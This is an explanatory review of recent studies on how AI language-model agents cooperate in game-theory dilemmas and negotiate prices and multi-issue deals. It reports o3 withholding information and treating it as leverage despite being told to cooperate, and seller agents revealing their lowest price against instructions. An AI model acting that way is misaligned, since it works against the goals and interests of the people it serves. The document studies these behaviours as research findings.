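A free rider in a public goods game earns more than a contributor, and the prompt in that experiment gave the agents no goal, so they could have been free riding simply to earn more. Yadav, Black and Sourbut removed that motive in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (April 2026). Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds at an imaginary company. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four of the 100 pieces of information spread among the agents. Agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks. Sending is free, and the sender keeps a copy. The prompt tells every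 agent to maximize the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others.

A simple script completes 204 tasks by requesting whatever it needs, sending whatever others request and submitting immediately. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, though it is stronger than o3-mini, which reached 50%. More capable models didn't generally do worse, despite the paper's title. Across the eight models, the correlation between output and a common measure of general ability was 0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

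Low output could mean that agents were unwilling to share or that they were bad at the job. To separate the two, Yadav and colleagues automated either the requests or the answers. When software made all the requests, the agents only had to answer them and submit tasks, so low output suggested unwillingness. When software answered all the requests, the agents had to ask for the right pieces and submit tasks, so low output suggested incompetence. The table gives output as a percentage of the script's.

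| Model | Nothing automated | Software asks | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 Mini could do the work but withheld information. The private notes that agents wrote each round support this for o3. A keyword search found language about withholding, leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first in 39% of o3's notes, and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. The exercise didn't involve trade, but o3 called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip" and planned to hold pieces back until others had replied.

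The evidence against o3-mini is much weaker. Only 0.1% of its notes contained such language, and it answered 95% of requests when nothing was automated. When software made the requests, o3-mini answered 77% of them, but it submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95%. Failing to submit its own finished work isn't withholding, and the stream of automatic requests may have confused the model, so this condition doesn't measure willingness to share as cleanly as Yadav and colleagues suggest.

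The remedies that worked also differed by model. A bonus for each piece sent, worth 10% of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100. GPT-5 Mini's output rose from 79 tasks to 137 with the bonus and to 157 when the prompt spelled out the best procedure, so part of its problem was probably not knowing what to do. Hiding some public information, including the other agents' revenues, raised o3's output by 22% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%.

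### Longer memories

In May 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues found in *The Memory Curse* that AI agents often cooperate less when they can see a longer record of past dealings. In theory, such a record should help an agent in a long business relationship cooperate, since it can reward good behavior and punish bad. The researchers had copies of seven open models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The prompt asked for written reasoning and told the agents to aim for long-term rewards. The researchers varied how many past rounds an agent could see, from none to 80.

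Seeing one or two past rounds usually raised cooperation. As the visible history grew, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or above in the other ten. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it saw two rounds and 21% when it saw 80. Llama 3.3 70B almost always cooperated in three of the games whenever it saw at least one past round, but its cooperation fell sharply in the trust game.

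A long history could reduce cooperation because long prompts confuse a model, or because they contain more defections to react to. To test which explanation was right, Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation. The prompt stayed the same length, but cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the models were reacting to the record's content rather than its length. One early defection provokes retaliation, and a long record keeps both in the prompt for dozens of rounds.

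Liu and colleagues also paired agents that saw two rounds of history with agents that saw 80. The agents with the longer history defected more, by 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout in the trust game. Very long memories may also make people less cooperative, as they did in a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues that Liu and colleagues cite. A firm could give its agent a shorter record of each supplier, but the agent would then lose track of which suppliers had cheated it repeatedly.

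### Reasoning, training or history?

A model could defect because of the reasoning it does before choosing, its developer's training or the history it sees. Replacing the history isolates its effect. The effects of reasoning and training are harder to separate, because a reasoning model such as o1-mini differs from Llama 3.3 in both. Comparing models from one developer helps, but even those can differ in ways other than whether they reason.

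A better test keeps the model the same and changes only how much it reasons. The results so far are mixed. More reasoning effort made o3-mini contribute more. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched on and off, and both versions earned 1.77 points a round in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation earns 2. Written reasoning did reduce cooperation in some of Liu and colleagues' models. When it could see 80 rounds, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time if it gave only its decision and 7% if it reasoned first. But Liu and colleagues chose that comparison from the game in which reasoning hurt the model most, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

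Reasoning can therefore reduce cooperation, but doesn't always. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 both reason at length, yet Gemini shared nearly everything and o3 treated information as something to trade. Training is a likely reason for such differences, although no experiment here isolates its effect. Liu and colleagues gave Mistral 7B a little extra training on reasoning about the long-term benefits of cooperation in the public goods game. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which it hadn't trained on. Since 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, the model may simply have learned to cooperate. Nobody tested whether it would still defend itself against a partner that always defects.

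Larger models also cooperate more than smaller ones in some families, which doesn't fit well with the idea that capability makes models selfish. With 80 rounds visible, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, while the 20B version cooperated in 21%. Affonso saw a similar trend among Anthropic's models, though they faced different opponents. Size didn't increase GPT-OSS's cooperation in the public goods game, where it fell to 4% for the larger model and 5% for the smaller.

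Models also sometimes defect in response to their partner's behavior rather than out of selfishness. In the October 2026 reputation study, for example, the reasoning models cooperated far more with generous partners than with exploitative ones. But a selfish player would also cooperate while its partner could still retaliate, so the last round is a better test, and only some of those models kept cooperating in it.

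### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Whoever sets the rules can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish agent. In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways to do this, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B and the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played one another in every combination. Each had instructions to maximize its own points, so the experiment tests whether the rules work for self-interested agents, not how kind the models are.

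The four games were all social dilemmas:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0.
- In the public goods game, three players contribute to a pot that grows by half before they share it equally.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more while the other decides whether to share the returns. They get 10 each if both cooperate and 4 each if neither does.
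- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the seller who named it gets 2 more and the other 2 less. Each gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both are at 2. Cooperation here means keeping prices high, which would hurt real customers.

In a single round with no added rules, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time, including the two that weren't reasoning models. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers now train even non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models, which would make the two kinds less distinct.

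The first mechanism is repetition, in which the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and can see the last three rounds. That probability is high enough that the threat of retaliation makes steady cooperation worthwhile.

The second is reputation, where agents get a new partner every round but can see what that partner did recently. In a fuller version, they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, which can reveal whether a past defection was a justified punishment.

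The third is a mediator, which plays on behalf of any agent that delegates its choice. Each agent proposes a plan for the mediator, the agents vote, and everyone knows the winning plan in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. If one player has delegated, the other gets 2 points by delegating too, but only 1 by defecting on its own.

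The fourth is a contract that sets payments between the players according to what each one does. The agents again propose and vote, and the winning contract takes effect only if all of them accept it. Suppose that under a contract for the prisoner's dilemma, anyone who cooperates collects 2 points from the other player. If both cooperate, their payments cancel out and each keeps 2 points. Someone who defects on a cooperator gets 3 − 2 = 1, which is less than they would get by cooperating.

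All four mechanisms can support full cooperation in theory, but none guarantees it, because universal defection remains an equilibrium. In practice, their effects differed greatly. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average, where 0% is what they would earn if everyone defected and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average |
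|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6% | 3% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 36% | 33% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation | 41% | 4% | 17% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 2% | 10% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 67% | 47% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 71% | 88% | 78% | 80% |

Contracts and mediators worked best because one well-designed proposal was often enough. Once the agents had adopted it, even a weaker model only had to recognize that cooperating was in its interest. GPT-4o often failed to do this. With a mediator available, it achieved only 24% of the possible gain, while the Claude and Gemini models achieved 85% or more. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that delegating to the mediator was the best choice but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

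A mechanism that works for the group can still leave an individual agent worse off. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the gain from full cooperation, because other players paid it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1.00 it would have earned if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice".

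As with people, cooperation weakened when partners changed, partly because an agent couldn't count on meeting the same partner again. It had to rely on later partners to reward or punish it, and to judge from their records whether they would. The models judged those records badly. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. That partner may have been punishing a defector, so punishment could spread to agents that didn't deserve it. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, models other than Gemini defected 50% to 100% of the time, which gave them bad records from the start. The models cooperated even less when they saw a fuller record, which should have helped them recognize justified punishments.

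Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a market in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. This switching drove out the remaining cooperators when there were no added rules. Adding repetition, mediators or contracts moved the population to almost full cooperation, because models that handled the rules badly lost their users.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

Contracts between firms usually cover more than a choice between two actions. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether agents could write useful contracts in a richer trading game, CT-Bench. Two copies of a model try to cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares, and each move uses up a chip of the square's color. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, so they often need each other's chips. Only a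 player who reaches the goal scores, getting 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over. The best possible joint score is 140. Each agent is prompted to maximize its own score.

In one version of the game, players swap chips immediately. In another, they promise to spend chips on some of each other's later moves, which they can fail to do. The six models broke 32% of these promises on average, sometimes because they had run out of chips. In the two families with models of different sizes, the larger model broke fewer promises. Llama 4 Maverick broke 13% and Scout 53%, while Qwen3 235B broke 39% and Qwen3 30B broke 94%.

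Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a binding contract before their first move. In one type of contract, the players agree which squares each will pay for, a judge model turns the agreement into code, and the game makes the payments automatically. In another, the conversation is the contract, and the judge model decides at each move whether it applies. In a third, the players agree to transfer points when one of them reaches the goal. The table shows joint scores as a percentage of the maximum.

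| Contract | Added to promises | Added to immediate swaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 81% |
| Squares, in code | 89% | 84% |
| Squares, in plain language | 75% | 73% |
| Points, in code | 78% | 82% |

Coded contracts for squares raised the joint score by 12 percentage points when agents would otherwise have relied on promises. Compared with immediate swaps, the gain was only 3 points, about as large as the uncertainty in the averages. Binding contracts are therefore most useful when one side must act first and trust the other to follow. Even then, nearly all of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and the two Qwen models. The scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and the two Llama models changed by no more than 2 points.

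Plain-language contracts did worse than no contract. On boards where each player needed two of the other's chips, both types of contract for squares covered only about 1.3 squares per player, so the agents still had to trade. Agents with plain-language contracts made fewer trades, often reasoning that the contract had already settled the matter. Poor enforcement doesn't explain the worse results, since the judge made only 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves.

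Contracts also helped the two sides unequally. On half of the boards, the stronger player could reach the goal alone and the weaker player needed help. Compared with promises, coded contracts for squares raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The stronger player rarely used its ability to reach the goal alone to ask for more, and in 49% of these contracts the two sides agreed to pay for the same number of squares. Both players earned more than they could have alone in only 6% of these games. A firm in the stronger position would gain little from such a contract unless its agent asked for something in return.

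## How do AI models divide a fixed gain?

When price is the only issue, some AI models bargain hard and others give away most of the gain, which costs their principals money. A few do either, depending on how the prompt is worded.

### Offers in the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game is the simplest test, and people usually offer 40% to 50% in it. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) gave six models sums from $10 to $10,000 to divide. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. The researchers ran each combination 50 times. No one received the offers. To study responders, the researchers asked each model for the lowest share it would accept, so the study has minimum shares but no rejection rates.

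| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share (average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

An offer of 20% would meet the average minimum of four of these models, but not that of Mistral or Llama 3.2.

Araujo and Uhlig describe three patterns. A model may offer almost nothing, as a payoff-maximizer would, close to half, as people do, or well over half, which they call the "altruistic" mode. Most models didn't keep to one pattern. Llama 3.3's offers averaged 44%, close to what people offer, but it offered about 72 percentage points less when advising a person than when playing for itself. It gave away nearly everything when playing for itself against another AI. DeepSeek offered people 27 points more than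 it offered AIs, while Gemma offered people 24 points less. When the stakes were ten times higher, four models offered 5 to 13 points less, GPT-5 mini offered the same and Gemma offered more.

A proposer can lose as much by offering too little as by offering too much. Araujo and Uhlig estimated how much of the best available payoff each proposer would lose if people refused any offer below 25%. When advising one person how to divide money with another, GPT-5 mini would have lost 92% of that payoff and Gemma all of it, because people would have refused their low offers. Llama 3.3, playing for itself, would have lost 96% by giving the money away. These figures are rough because real people don't all have the same cutoff.

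The generous models mostly attributed their offers to the risk of refusal. Mistral advised one user to keep $1 of $10 so that the other player, an AI, would be sure to accept. In their revised abstract, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the "altruistic" offers reflect this risk. If so, the models misjudged it. Llama 3.3 would itself have accepted 10% on average, and it is hard to imagine a responder who would turn down half but take 90%. Araujo and Uhlig also warn that a model's stated reasons may differ from what produced its offer. They suspect that training models to be helpful and polite made them too generous, but the experiment doesn't test this.

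### Bargaining over a house

Real haggling takes several rounds, and each side can learn from the other's offers. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four small OpenAI models bargained over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept no less than $225,000, so the middle of the range both could accept was $230,000. The human results came from an earlier experiment. Each model bargained with a copy of itself 100 times.

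| Bargainers | Median price | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | 65% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | 100% |

People settled in the middle, while two of the models typically settled at the lowest price the seller could accept. Sellers run on three of the four models often disclosed their lowest price early, against instructions. A buyer who knows that the seller will take $225,000 has no reason to pay more. People also tried harder to learn about the other side, with listening and probing making up 30% of their tactics but less than 5% of any model's.

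Shah and colleagues also report that people opened near the middle of the zone, while the models' buyers opened at its edge, at $225,000. The evidence on human openings is doubtful. The published "anchor" is the center of a curve fitted to a bargainer's offers. For people, this anchor is $230,500 for buyers and $229,500 for sellers. If these were opening offers, the typical buyer would have started by offering more than the typical seller asked.

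In another experiment, Shah and colleagues varied the time pressure and outside options of one or both sides. When GPT-4o mini had details of the house, the median settlement was $225,000 in all six scenarios, whichever side had the stronger position. However, the buyer's prompt in these scenarios named $225,000 as its target price, so a buyer that opened there was following instructions. A similar target might explain the low openings in the main experiment.

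Self-play also can't show whether these models are soft or tough overall, because each model bargains against itself. When GPT-4o mini sold to itself at $225,000, it got the worst possible result as the seller and the best possible result as the buyer.

### Do better models bargain better?

Shah and colleagues concluded that they don't, but all four of their models were small and cheap, and later results contradict their conclusion. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) had 13 models bargain over a price with a simulated counterpart, 1,800 times each. A program with a hidden reservation price, urgency and attitude made the counterpart's decisions, and GPT-5.2 only put them into words. Every model therefore faced the same opponent, which self-play and cross-play can't ensure.

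GPT-4o mini, one of the four models in the house sale, captured 19% of the available gain, counting failed negotiations as zero. The 12 newer models captured between 52% and 69%. Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 did best, at about 69% each, while Gemini 3.1 Pro captured 64%, GPT-5.5 61% and GPT-5.4 53%. GPT-4o mini reached a deal in only 52% of the cases where one was possible, compared with at least 95% for each of the others. It also captured less than a simple rule, which got 39% by giving up 30% of the remaining distance to its reservation price with each offer.

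Newer models aren't always tougher, though. Claude Opus 4.7 captured 66%, slightly less than its predecessor. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 left more of the gain to the seller than GPT-4o mini did in one condition of a supply-chain exercise. Zhu and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5 took a larger share than MBA students in price bargaining.

A friendly counterpart could still get the strongest models to concede more. In some of Zhang and colleagues' negotiations, the counterpart's messages gave honest clues to its attitude, which should have helped a skilled bargainer. But all 13 models captured a smaller share of the gain than in otherwise similar negotiations without the clues. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 lost the most, about 6 percentage points. According to Zhang and colleagues, warm messages led models to concede too much. Judging the counterpart well didn't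 guarantee a good price either. Grok 4.20 made the most accurate estimates of the counterpart's hidden traits but captured only 60% of the gain.

### A tournament of 15,000 negotiations

In April 2026, Bergemann and colleagues set five models against one another to find out which ways of bargaining work. They gave the models separate commands for sending a message, making a binding offer and accepting one, so a program could calculate each side's share, track its concessions and detect any deal beyond its reservation price. In ordinary chat, someone has to judge what the two sides agreed, because "I could maybe do $900" might be an offer, a hint or a remark about the market. The program's calculations can also serve as a reward in training.

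Each model played buyer and seller against all five models, including itself, over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon listings. Each side knew only its own reservation price, and for 400 of the products the two prices left room for a deal. The seller named the first price, and the talks could last up to ten rounds. Every agent's prompt included advice to open ambitiously, pace its concessions and walk away when necessary, so the results partly measure how well each model followed that advice.

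The table covers the products with a bargaining zone. "Conceded" is the fraction of the gap between its last offer and its reservation price that an agent gave up per round.

| Model | Buyer: share | Buyer: deals | Buyer: conceded | Seller: share | Seller: deals | Seller: opening price | Seller: conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 47% | 77.0% | 95.6% | 3.04 × cost | 55% |
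| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 51% | 72.6% | 91.7% | 2.06 × cost | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 52% | 49.6% | 92.1% | 1.97 × cost | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 53% | 57.7% | 95.2% | 2.07 × cost | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 67% | 57.6% | 94.9% | 2.14 × cost | 54% |

OpenAI's o3 had the largest share of the gain and the highest deal rate as both buyer and seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got the smallest share and the fewest deals. Sellers took 63% of the gain on average, probably partly because they named the first price. Shares also depended heavily on the pairing. As a buyer, o3 kept 62% of the gain against DeepSeek-V3, while Flash kept only 12% against o3.

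Bergemann and colleagues summarize the winning strategy as an ambitious opening followed by well-judged concessions. For sellers, those concessions can be fast. Among the models acting as sellers, o3 conceded fastest, but it started at three times its cost. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowest and got a large share, but it also had the lowest deal rate, so it lost some sales by holding firm. Flash conceded quickly and still closed 95% of its deals. The penalty for conceding quickly therefore appears only among buyers, and mostly in one model.

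Results from only five models can't prove that the opening price causes the result, but other research offers some support. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports an experiment that varied who made the first offer, and buyers paid less on average when they went first. People get a similar advantage from patience. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study by Backus and colleagues of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which more patient buyers got lower prices.

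### How a tougher bargainer can close more deals

Bergemann and colleagues illustrate their game with the sale of a used laptop. The seller's reservation price is $900 and the buyer's is $1,200, so the joint gain is $300. The seller asks $1,400, the buyer offers $950, the seller comes down to $1,150, and the buyer offers $1,050. The seller accepts, and each side gains $150.

This buyer conceded $100 of the $250 between its first offer and its limit, or 40%, in its second offer. If it had conceded 67%, as Flash did on average, it would have offered about $1,118 and kept 27% of the gain. At o3's 47%, it would have offered $1,068 and kept 44%. The seller would presumably have accepted either offer, so conceding faster would have gained the buyer nothing.

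Now suppose the seller opens at $2,700, three times its cost, and lowers its price each round by 55% of the remaining distance to $900, as o3 did on average. Both buyers below start at $950.

| Round | Seller asks | Buyer conceding 67% offers | Buyer conceding 47% offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,700 | $950 | $950 |
| 2 | $1,710 | $1,118 | $1,068 |
| 3 | $1,265 | $1,173 | $1,130 |

The seller's next price would be $1,064, so it accepts either buyer's third offer. The buyer that concedes quickly keeps 9% of the gain, and the slower one keeps 23%. The seller came down quickly enough that its extreme opening didn't prevent a deal, but that opening gave the buyer one more round to raise its own offer.

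The example also suggests why a quick conceder might lose deals. In round three the seller is still asking more than the buyer can pay. The fast buyer has only $27 left to give, so agreement depends almost entirely on the seller. If the buyer decides that no deal is possible and leaves, both sides lose a worthwhile trade. Flash's results fit this account. Across its five opponents, its deal rate as a buyer rose with the seller's average concession rate, from 83.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the slowest seller to concede, to 91.5% against o3. No other buyer showed this pattern. Flash also ended its negotiations soonest, after 5.7 rounds on average.

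Flash did worst on cheap items, where the bargaining zone is usually narrow. It kept 17% of the gain when the buyer's reservation price was in the lowest fifth and 30% when that price was in the highest fifth. The share o3 kept stayed between 44% and 50%.

Hard bargaining also pushed some counterparts into deals they should have refused. On the 200 products without a bargaining zone, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its own reservation price 11.5% of the time, and Flash did so 9.5% of the time. As a seller, o3 never went below its own reservation price on these products.

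### Can training make a model bargain better?

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and 14B, first to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. The models then bargained with GPT-4.1 under reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and shifts toward those that earn a higher reward. The table gives their results against GPT-4.1, again only for cases where a bargaining zone existed.

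| Agent | Deals: untrained | Deals: after imitation | Deals: after reinforcement | Share: untrained | Share: after imitation | Share: after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70% | 86% | 70% | 22% | 41% | 20% |
| 8B seller | 80% | 70% | 78% | 33% | 61% | 32% |
| 14B buyer | 97% | 72% | 96% | 23% | 45% | 22% |
| 14B seller | 97% | 49% | 99% | 39% | 58% | 40% |

Imitation made the models hold out for better terms. Their shares rose sharply, and their deal rates fell in every case but one. The exception was the 8B buyer, which had been so poor at the task that it improved on both measures. Reinforcement learning then almost exactly reversed these changes. The same pattern held against o3-mini, which the models hadn't bargained with in training.

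Multiplying the deal rate by the share roughly gives what each agent earned over all its negotiations. By this measure, imitation raised earnings for three of the four agents despite the lost deals. The 14B buyer's earnings, for example, rose from 23% to 32% of the available gain. The 14B seller missed half of its deals, and its earnings fell from 38% to 29%.

After imitation training, the 8B seller accepted only 0.5% of impossible deals with GPT-4.1, but reinforcement learning brought the rate back to its original 4%. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this reversal to the reward. An agent earned points for its share of a deal, but none for walking away or for a deal beyond its reservation price, so it couldn't learn from the reward that a bad deal is worse than none.

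This can't be the whole explanation. When a failed negotiation earns zero, the average reward for share is roughly the deal rate times the share, and reinforcement learning lowered that product in six of the eight comparisons. For the 14B buyer, the product fell from 32% to 21%, even though this part of the reward favored raising it. Other parts of the reward may have contributed. One part gave points for not making or accepting worse terms than those already refused, and an agent that settles early has fewer chances to break that rule.

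Reinforcement learning can also produce a tougher bargainer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30B version of Qwen3 as a buyer, with a reward that fell below zero if it went over budget. At first its opening offers were close to the most it could pay. It soon learned to open very low, and many negotiations then ended in deadlock. With more training it learned to concede and persuade, and it recovered the lost deals while keeping a large share of the gain. This experiment added the penalty, used a larger model and a different opponent, and skipped the imitation stage, so it doesn't show which change led to the tougher bargaining.

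### What softness costs

For every $100 of possible gain in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, a firm that bought through Flash, the softer buyer, would have kept about $21, and one that bought through o3 would have kept about $46. Sellers received about $14 of the $25 difference, and the other $11 or $12 was lost because Flash missed more deals. These figures treat all products as equally valuable.

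An agent that concedes easily on price shouldn't get credit for cooperation, because a price concession only moves money from one side to the other unless it prevents a deal from failing. The models also mostly said they conceded to avoid a refusal, which doesn't suggest concern for the other side.

A high share doesn't prove skill either. The 14B seller held out for 58% and lost half its deals. A firm might reasonably accept a smaller share to settle quickly or to keep a good supplier, but one-off negotiations can't show what that goodwill is worth. An agent that concedes for such a reason should be able to say what its principal gets in return.

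## Do AI models find win-win deals as well as people do?

When the best models bargain with copies of themselves, they find more joint gain than trained business students do, but several well-known models find less. It is much less clear whether people and models find good deals together. The most detailed evidence comes from PieArena, which Zhu and colleagues published in February 2026 and later revised under the title *Ranking and Profiling Language Agents in Realistic Negotiation Scenarios*. The main scores are the same in both versions, but the revision is more cautious: the first abstract described "AGI-level performance", while the revision reports only "no evidence of a medium-or-larger difference" between students and GPT-5 on a seven-issue deal.

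### A job offer with six issues

In PieArena's main exercise, a recruiter and a candidate negotiate a short-term consulting job. They have six rounds of messages to settle the start date, division, city, monthly salary, signing bonus and housing allowance. Each side knows only its own scoring rules.

The candidate has debts, so up to a limit, they value a dollar of signing bonus more than a dollar of salary. The bonus costs the firm only slightly more than salary. Suppose moving $1,000 from salary to bonus is worth an extra $300 to the candidate and costs the firm an extra $50. The move adds $250 to their joint gain. If the candidate also accepts $100 less in salary, the candidate comes out $200 ahead and the firm $50 ahead. Negotiators who argue only about salary miss this trade, as well as gains from the housing allowance and the choice of division and city.

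The 23 pairs of students reached 87.4% of the maximum joint gain on average. Zhu and colleagues then had 13 models negotiate the same job 20 times against copies of themselves, with and without prompts that helped them plan. The percentages below cover only negotiations that ended in a valid deal.

| Model | Joint gain | Compared with students | Deals (of 20) | Joint gain with added prompts | Deals with added prompts (of 20) |
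|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | higher | 19 | 97.0% | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3% | higher | 20 | 94.8% | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 94.3% | higher | 18 | 94.1% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | no clear difference | 19 | 94.1% | 18 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 90.2% | no clear difference | 16 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | no clear difference | 19 | 96.2% | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 84.2% | no clear difference | 18 | 93.4% | 18 |
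| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.2% | lower | 19 | 86.0% | 17 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 81.4% | lower | 16 | 89.1% | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | lower | 18 | 89.5% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | lower | 19 | 90.3% | 20 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 78.0% | lower | 19 | 86.0% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | lower | 20 | 86.0% | 12 |

With only 23 pairs, the students' average is uncertain by almost 4 percentage points in either direction. GPT-5's lead of 8.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5's deficit of 7.5 points are both larger than that margin. Professional negotiators might not have done much better than the students. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Herbst and Schwarz in which professionals did not significantly outperform trained students.

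Claude Opus 4.5's low score is surprising because it was one of the newest models in the test. Its results varied very little, which suggests that it missed much the same trades every time. The score may be low because the researchers ran each model at its default settings, so some models that can reason at length may not have done so. But o4-mini, which was set to reason at high effort, did even worse.

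Poor arithmetic explains part of the pattern, because a model that can't tell what a package is worth will struggle to choose the best one. In negotiations between different models, GPT-5.2 always calculated the value of its own deal correctly, and GPT-5 almost always did. GPT-4.1 was right only 5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%. But o4-mini was right 96% of the time and found little joint gain, while Grok 3 was right 15% of the time and came close to the students. Finding a trade also depends on working out what the other side wants.

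The 13 models were also a favorable selection. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models, of which 232 responded reliably. They tested these on the sale of a site where no deal was possible, because the buyer wanted complete freedom to redevelop it and the seller insisted on preserving its current use. Within six attempts, 83 models failed at least once to walk away. Of the 149 that passed, only 20 completed the job negotiation six times in a row with matching terms, no broken rules and both sides better off. The researchers later dropped some of these and added newer models. Most chat models available at the time would therefore have been unreliable negotiators, however well GPT-5 performed.

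The models also had an advantage over the students because each model negotiated with a copy of itself, while each student faced someone with different habits. Negotiations between different models would be a fairer comparison. Zhu and colleagues ran thousands of these, but published each side's share rather than the joint gain.

The scoring rules may also favor models. Each side was told exactly how much every term was worth to it, so the task was to infer the other side's preferences and search for a good package. A firm rarely knows exactly how many days of delay it would accept for a lower price, so its agent would have to find out. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that people often struggle to state such preferences, and that the value of one term sometimes depends on the others.

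### Prompts that track the other side

With the added prompts, an agent takes two private steps before each message. In the first, it records both sides' offers, the best package the other side has proposed, and how much the other side seems to care about each issue. It marks each of these judgments as stated by the other side or as its own guess. In the second, it sets a goal for the round, chooses tactics and drafts a package. It is instructed to concede on issues that matter little to its own side in return for gains on those that matter more, a method the students had learned in their negotiation course.

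With these prompts, five models made significantly better deals than the students, and none made significantly worse ones. Six models improved significantly on their earlier results: Grok 3, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5. Some models improved just by recording the state of the negotiation, but planning had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved significantly when it only recorded the state, but lost most of that improvement when it also had to plan.

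Zhu and colleagues suggest that stronger models gained little because they already had these skills. The prompts may also help by making a model reason before it answers. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini normally do this anyway, and none of them gained significantly. But four of those five had little room to improve, so the results fit both explanations.

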